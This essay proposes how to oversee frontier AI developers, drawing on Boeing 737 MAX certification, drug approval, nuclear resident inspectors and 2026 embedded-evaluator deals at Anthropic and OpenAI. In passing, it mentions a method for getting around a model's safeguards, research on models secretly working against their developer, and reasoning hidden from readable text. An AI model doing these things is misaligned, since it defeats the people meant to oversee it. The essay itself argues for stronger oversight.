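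Restricting a model to vetted customers is more open to abuse. After the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Published criteria would reduce the problem, because any customer that met them, for instance by verifying its staff and keeping logs, could have access without asking an official for a favour.

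Some dangers are too urgent for any of this. If a model is attacking outside systems, or a known method lets strangers use it to design a pathogen, the developer has to stop it immediately and customers have to cope. They will cope better if they know beforehand that this can happen, so every developer should tell customers which functions the scheme can suspend without notice and advise them to keep a fallback for anything critical.

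### What appeal a developer should have

Ordinary withdrawals can follow the rule for British plugs, under which the examiner gives written reasons and 28 days to reply. During that time the public register should show that the certificate is under review, so that a customer about to sign a long contract knows it may be withdrawn.

An emergency restriction has to take effect before the developer can reply, so the appeal has to be fast. The scheme owner could give written reasons the same day. A panel of three technical experts, none of them employed by the scheme owner or a rival developer, would then repeat the disputed test within three working days. The restriction would lapse after 14 days unless the panel renewed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a stricter limit for government orders, under which the Fable 5 suspension would have needed a court's approval by 15 June.

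For Fable 5, such a panel could have checked whether Amazon's method worked and how much dangerous capability it gave people beyond what they could already get from other models. If Anthropic was right that rival models had the same weakness, suspending Fable 5 alone did little to stop attackers. That would have been a good reason to lift the order, but also to examine the rival models. The panel should be able to recommend such an examination, because otherwise a developer could win its appeal by showing that its rivals' models were equally unsafe, and those models would go unexamined.

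Courts are still needed for questions engineers can't settle, such as whether the government had the power to act at all. How much they can help depends on the statute. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's separate decision to label it a supply chain risk, and a judge threw out the directive, according to Geo News. An export-control order would be harder to challenge, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger could mainly argue that the order violated the Constitution or that the department exceeded its powers. A statute for frontier AI should not copy this exemption. It could let a judge with access to classified evidence review the order within days, while the restriction stays in force.

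## Overseeing a handful of firms

Three independent experts may be hard to find for an appeal panel, because most people qualified to judge frontier AI appeals work for the developers. Having so few firms makes some of a scheme's work harder and some easier, and aviation regulators have dealt with both effects for decades.

### What is easier with few firms

An examiner with only five developers to watch can get to know each one well. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) suggest in *An FDA for AI?* that a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may need an industry with few firms in order to work. A regulator can keep track of what a few firms are developing, and large firms can afford staff to answer its questions. Frontier training also uses so much computing power that the company supplying it might notice a training run the developer had not declared.

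Close examination would also cost these firms very little beside what they spend on development.

Rivals can help too, because they test one another's products and hire one another's staff. Amazon, which builds its own models, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. A developer may also report a rival because an accident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them.

The same firms also seek approval repeatedly. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company behaves well with the FDA partly because its profits depend on approval of its next products. A developer that releases several models a year would have even more reason to stay on good terms with whoever approves them.

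### What is harder

Most of the expertise that examiners need is inside the firms. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 commentary, a former White House staff member writes that they knew nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience.

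An examiner may also hope for a job at the company. Evidence from other regulators is mixed on how much this matters. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for the private sector in periods of strict enforcement, which suggests that banks were paying for expertise rather than leniency. There are few possible employers in AI, so an examiner who offends one loses a large share of the jobs available.

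With five firms, it is also hard to learn from experience whether oversight works. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident every year, and a new examination scheme has no effect. Over four years, the firms would have four incidents on average, but they would have a 21% chance of two or fewer, in which case the scheme would appear to have at least halved the rate.

Finally, the threat of exclusion is less believable when a firm's customers have few alternatives, as in aviation. Browser makers could drop Symantec because other certificate authorities were ready to take its customers.

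### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new design, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to issue a *type certificate*, which confirms that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply (the certification basis) and on whether the manufacturer will prove that the design meets each one by calculation, laboratory test or flight. If no existing rule covers a new feature, the FAA writes a special condition for it.

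The FAA does not have the staff to check everything, so the law lets it appoint a manufacturer's own employees to make findings on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a design from 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS could originally move it by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to lower speeds, where a false reading from one sensor was enough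 to activate it. Such readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

### What the inquiries found

A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Information about it was scattered across many documents, and key FAA staff did not learn how much Boeing had expanded it. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and eventually 79.

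Boeing's delegated employees were also under pressure. In a 2016 internal survey that a US House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. However, a committee appointed by the transport secretary defended delegation in general and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would have made it safer.

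The FAA was slow to withdraw its approval. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, European authorities a day later, and the FAA the day after that. An agency that has approved a product may find it hard to admit it was wrong, which is a good reason to let a second body, perhaps in another country, order its own restrictions.

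The MAX also weakens parts of the case for having few firms. The FAA could have examined Boeing closely but left most of the work to Boeing's staff. There is no public sign that Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, noticed the fault. A competitor can test a finished product but can't see a late change in an internal document. The crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, but the prospect of such a loss hadn't made it careful enough beforehand.

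A frontier developer could make the same kind of change by showing an examiner an agent that can only read files, then later letting it delete them without updating the safety assessment. If the developer's own staff decided whether the change mattered, the examiner might never hear of it.

### The reforms and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation. The FAA now has to approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer and assign them an FAA adviser. The FAA can't delegate findings on a critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose more about such systems, and supervisors who interfere with employees acting for the FAA face fines.

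In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Everyone survived. The reforms had mostly dealt with design, but this was a manufacturing error. A month later an expert group set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's delegated employees could still face retaliation through matters such as pay. The FAA's head told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too heavily on checking paperwork.

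The FAA then sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limited production of the MAX to 38 a month, a cap it raised to 42 in October 2025. The cap is a useful precedent for AI because airlines kept the aircraft they had, while Boeing could not increase production until it satisfied the FAA. An AI scheme could similarly let customers keep a model that is safe enough while limiting the computing power its developer puts into the next one.

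### Copying type certification for AI

In 2024 Cole Salvador proposed certifying frontier models much as the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would first need a "Training Authorization". To get it, the developer would describe the model, forecast how its abilities would grow, give a timetable and agree to safety and security measures that the regulator could verify.

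While the model trained, the regulator and the developer would write the certification basis, a list of specific requirements for deployment. The developer would also plan experiments to prove that the model met each requirement. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions under which the developer could deploy it, along with instructions for keeping it safe.

Starting oversight before training is an advantage because a model can do harm long before anyone sells it. The developer's forecast of the model's abilities could also serve as an early warning. If a developer predicted that its model would solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and it solved 60%, the regulator could demand stronger containment months before release.

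In support of the proposal, Salvador reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. But the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened abroad, so this count leaves out the 346 people who died in them, although the FAA had certified the aircraft type. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also do much to keep the number low, and certifying a design does not provide them.

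The bigger difficulty is the certification basis. The FAA starts with rules that engineers have built up over decades, often after accidents, and writes special conditions for the exceptions. For a frontier model, almost everything would be a special condition, which the regulator would have to write during a single training run with the help of the company it was regulating. Salvador lists writing complete requirements and making tests reliable among the unsolved problems. Certifying the MAX also took about five years, but developers replace their models within months.

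### What approval regulation assumes

Salvador's scheme is an example of what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Certification becomes approval regulation only if the law forbids firms to proceed without a certificate. Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that let approval regulation work for medicines and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

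| Assumption | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can tell what the product is | The law defines a new drug, usually a particular molecule | Further training or new software can change the risk, so it is unclear what counts as a new model |
| It can tell which firm is responsible | One company submits the application | The developers are well known, but companies that build on their models can alter the risk |
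| Tests can measure the risk | Researchers know the common harms and how to estimate their probability | Some harms have no known probability, and others may not have occurred to anyone |
| It can see whether firms carry out tests | Companies register trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Developers test in private and do not always record what they did |
| It can see what firms develop | An unapproved drug is hard to sell through doctors and insurers | Large training runs are visible to whoever supplies the computers, but small changes are not |

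The problem in the third row is the hardest to fix. Drug researchers know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure it, but testers who attack an AI model to find its weaknesses can test only for harms they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests done before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A scheme can do more about what the regulator sees, though even the FDA struggles to get information after it approves a drug. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. If an AI certificate allows a release on condition that the developer runs more tests, somebody has to check that it runs them.

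Carpenter and Ezell also explain why approval just before release may come too late. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf and harm almost nobody, but somebody may steal a model that its developer decided not to release. As a possible remedy, they consider requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres that train and store models.

They stress that approval regulation is still possible, because policy and the industry's structure could change to meet the conditions. An examiner who works inside the company would see its tests as they happen, which would deal with the fourth row of the table and part of the fifth.

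### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, normally at least two. They live nearby, can enter any part of the plant without notice, and must normally leave the plant after seven years. The plants' owners pay for them through fees to the NRC, so an owner can't dismiss an inspector or hire a friendlier one.

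Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants have still missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold back the pressure. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner money.

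Large American banks also have resident examiners. Regulators had teams of them inside JPMorgan Chase, including about 65 people from one agency, when its traders lost $6.2 billion in 2012. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank did find problems but failed to get them fixed. The bank had 31 unresolved findings when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

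The evidence for continuous supervision is better than these failures suggest. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared banks that rank among the largest in their Federal Reserve district, which supervisors watch more closely, with similar banks that rank lower in other districts. The closely watched banks held safer loans and were no less profitable. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied savings banks whose supervisor lost most of its staff when its office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. With fewer examinations, those banks took more risks and failed more often. Both studies could compare many banks, but a study of AI developers would have only a handful of firms.

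Nuclear operators also examine one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends weeks at a site and gives it a rating, which INPO shares with the industry's chief executives but not the public. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. The average American reactor went from several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to less than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was tightening its rules over the same period.

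INPO criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely, argued that its peer pressure worked partly because the NRC could step in.

AI developers could copy INPO's model more easily than most industries could, since there are few of them and a disaster at one would hurt them all. But INPO's members were mostly local monopolies that could share their methods without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and a visiting engineer from a rival would learn about unreleased models, so the reviewers would have to come from somewhere other than rival developers.

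### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to the staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way of paying for them.

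By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. This is a clear improvement on the agreement that made METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol subject to OpenAI's approval.

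METR is the only evaluator at Anthropic with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a harsh report might hurt that work even if Accenture owns no Anthropic shares.

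Even METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The architecture could matter for safety. For example, a new one might let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read instead of in written text, and an examiner would want to know that before relying on the text.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank inspectors also have a legal right to be there, while METR has access under an agreement with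 Anthropic, which chose it.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four organisations will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
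- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he had offered outside researchers "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's assessors are approached by an employee who is not on an approved list, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat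 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

The rule about employees seems the most damaging. At Boeing, some of the people who knew about the problems were employees under pressure, and an examiner who can talk to such employees only with the company's knowledge is less likely to hear the truth. OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Whatever the reason, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. A scheme should guarantee private interviews and let any employee request one.

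### California's order and the experts' report

California has considered making embedded evaluation compulsory. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider whether to require all large frontier developers to host IVOs, the state-designated verifiers, on site. The order describes the verifiers' work as "periodic audits and evaluations", which could mean much less than a permanent presence. The agency also had to consider independent checks on safety frameworks, a verified "kill switch" and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The order places no new duties on developers.

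The agency wrote its report in consultation with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield. Its recommendations include state baseline standards and independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News). This scheme resembles the regulatory markets Hadfield and Clark proposed, but with more direct public control.

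CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would consider assigning verifiers itself and could revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. If the state assigned verifiers, it would remove much of that pressure, though METR might still need a developer's goodwill to get informal help.

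State officials could also order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat. All of this needs legislation, and the legislature does not return until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

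One recommendation may work against the others. The report suggests funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, which would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a brief one. A charge based on revenue or computing power would raise the same money without this effect.

### What resident examiners would cost

Placing 30 resident examiners at each of five developers would cost $150 million a year if each examiner earned $1 million, roughly what Thomas says a good AI engineer earns. That is 15 times the budget that the Associated Press reports for the US government's testing centre, and almost twice that of its British counterpart.

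The sum is small for the developers. Each one's share would be $30 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion but almost 4% for one that earns $800 million, so it would be fairer to base the charge partly on revenue. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them if they spend it evenly.

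Access to the developers' models would add to the cost of salaries. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. One such investigation a month at each of five developers would add about $24 million a year. The scheme should pay for this access from the common charge, so that a developer can't end an investigation by cutting off free credits.

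Recruiting 150 suitable examiners would be harder than funding them, but not all of them need to be AI researchers. Security engineers can test whether a model can reach the internet, accountants can compare purchases of computing power with declared training runs, and former bank or nuclear inspectors can check whether a company follows its own procedures. If a third needed frontier research experience, the scheme would have to recruit 50 such people, and many of the others would cost less than $1 million each.

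Examiners should rotate between developers every few years, which would also let them compare companies. They should have to wait before taking a job in the industry. For one year after they leave, American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised. With five developers that rule would be too narrow, because an examiner could please the whole industry and then join a company they hadn't supervised. A ban covering every frontier developer would put off good applicants unless the scheme paid former examiners while they waited. If 30 examiners left each year on full pay, this would add $30 million, a fifth of the original cost.
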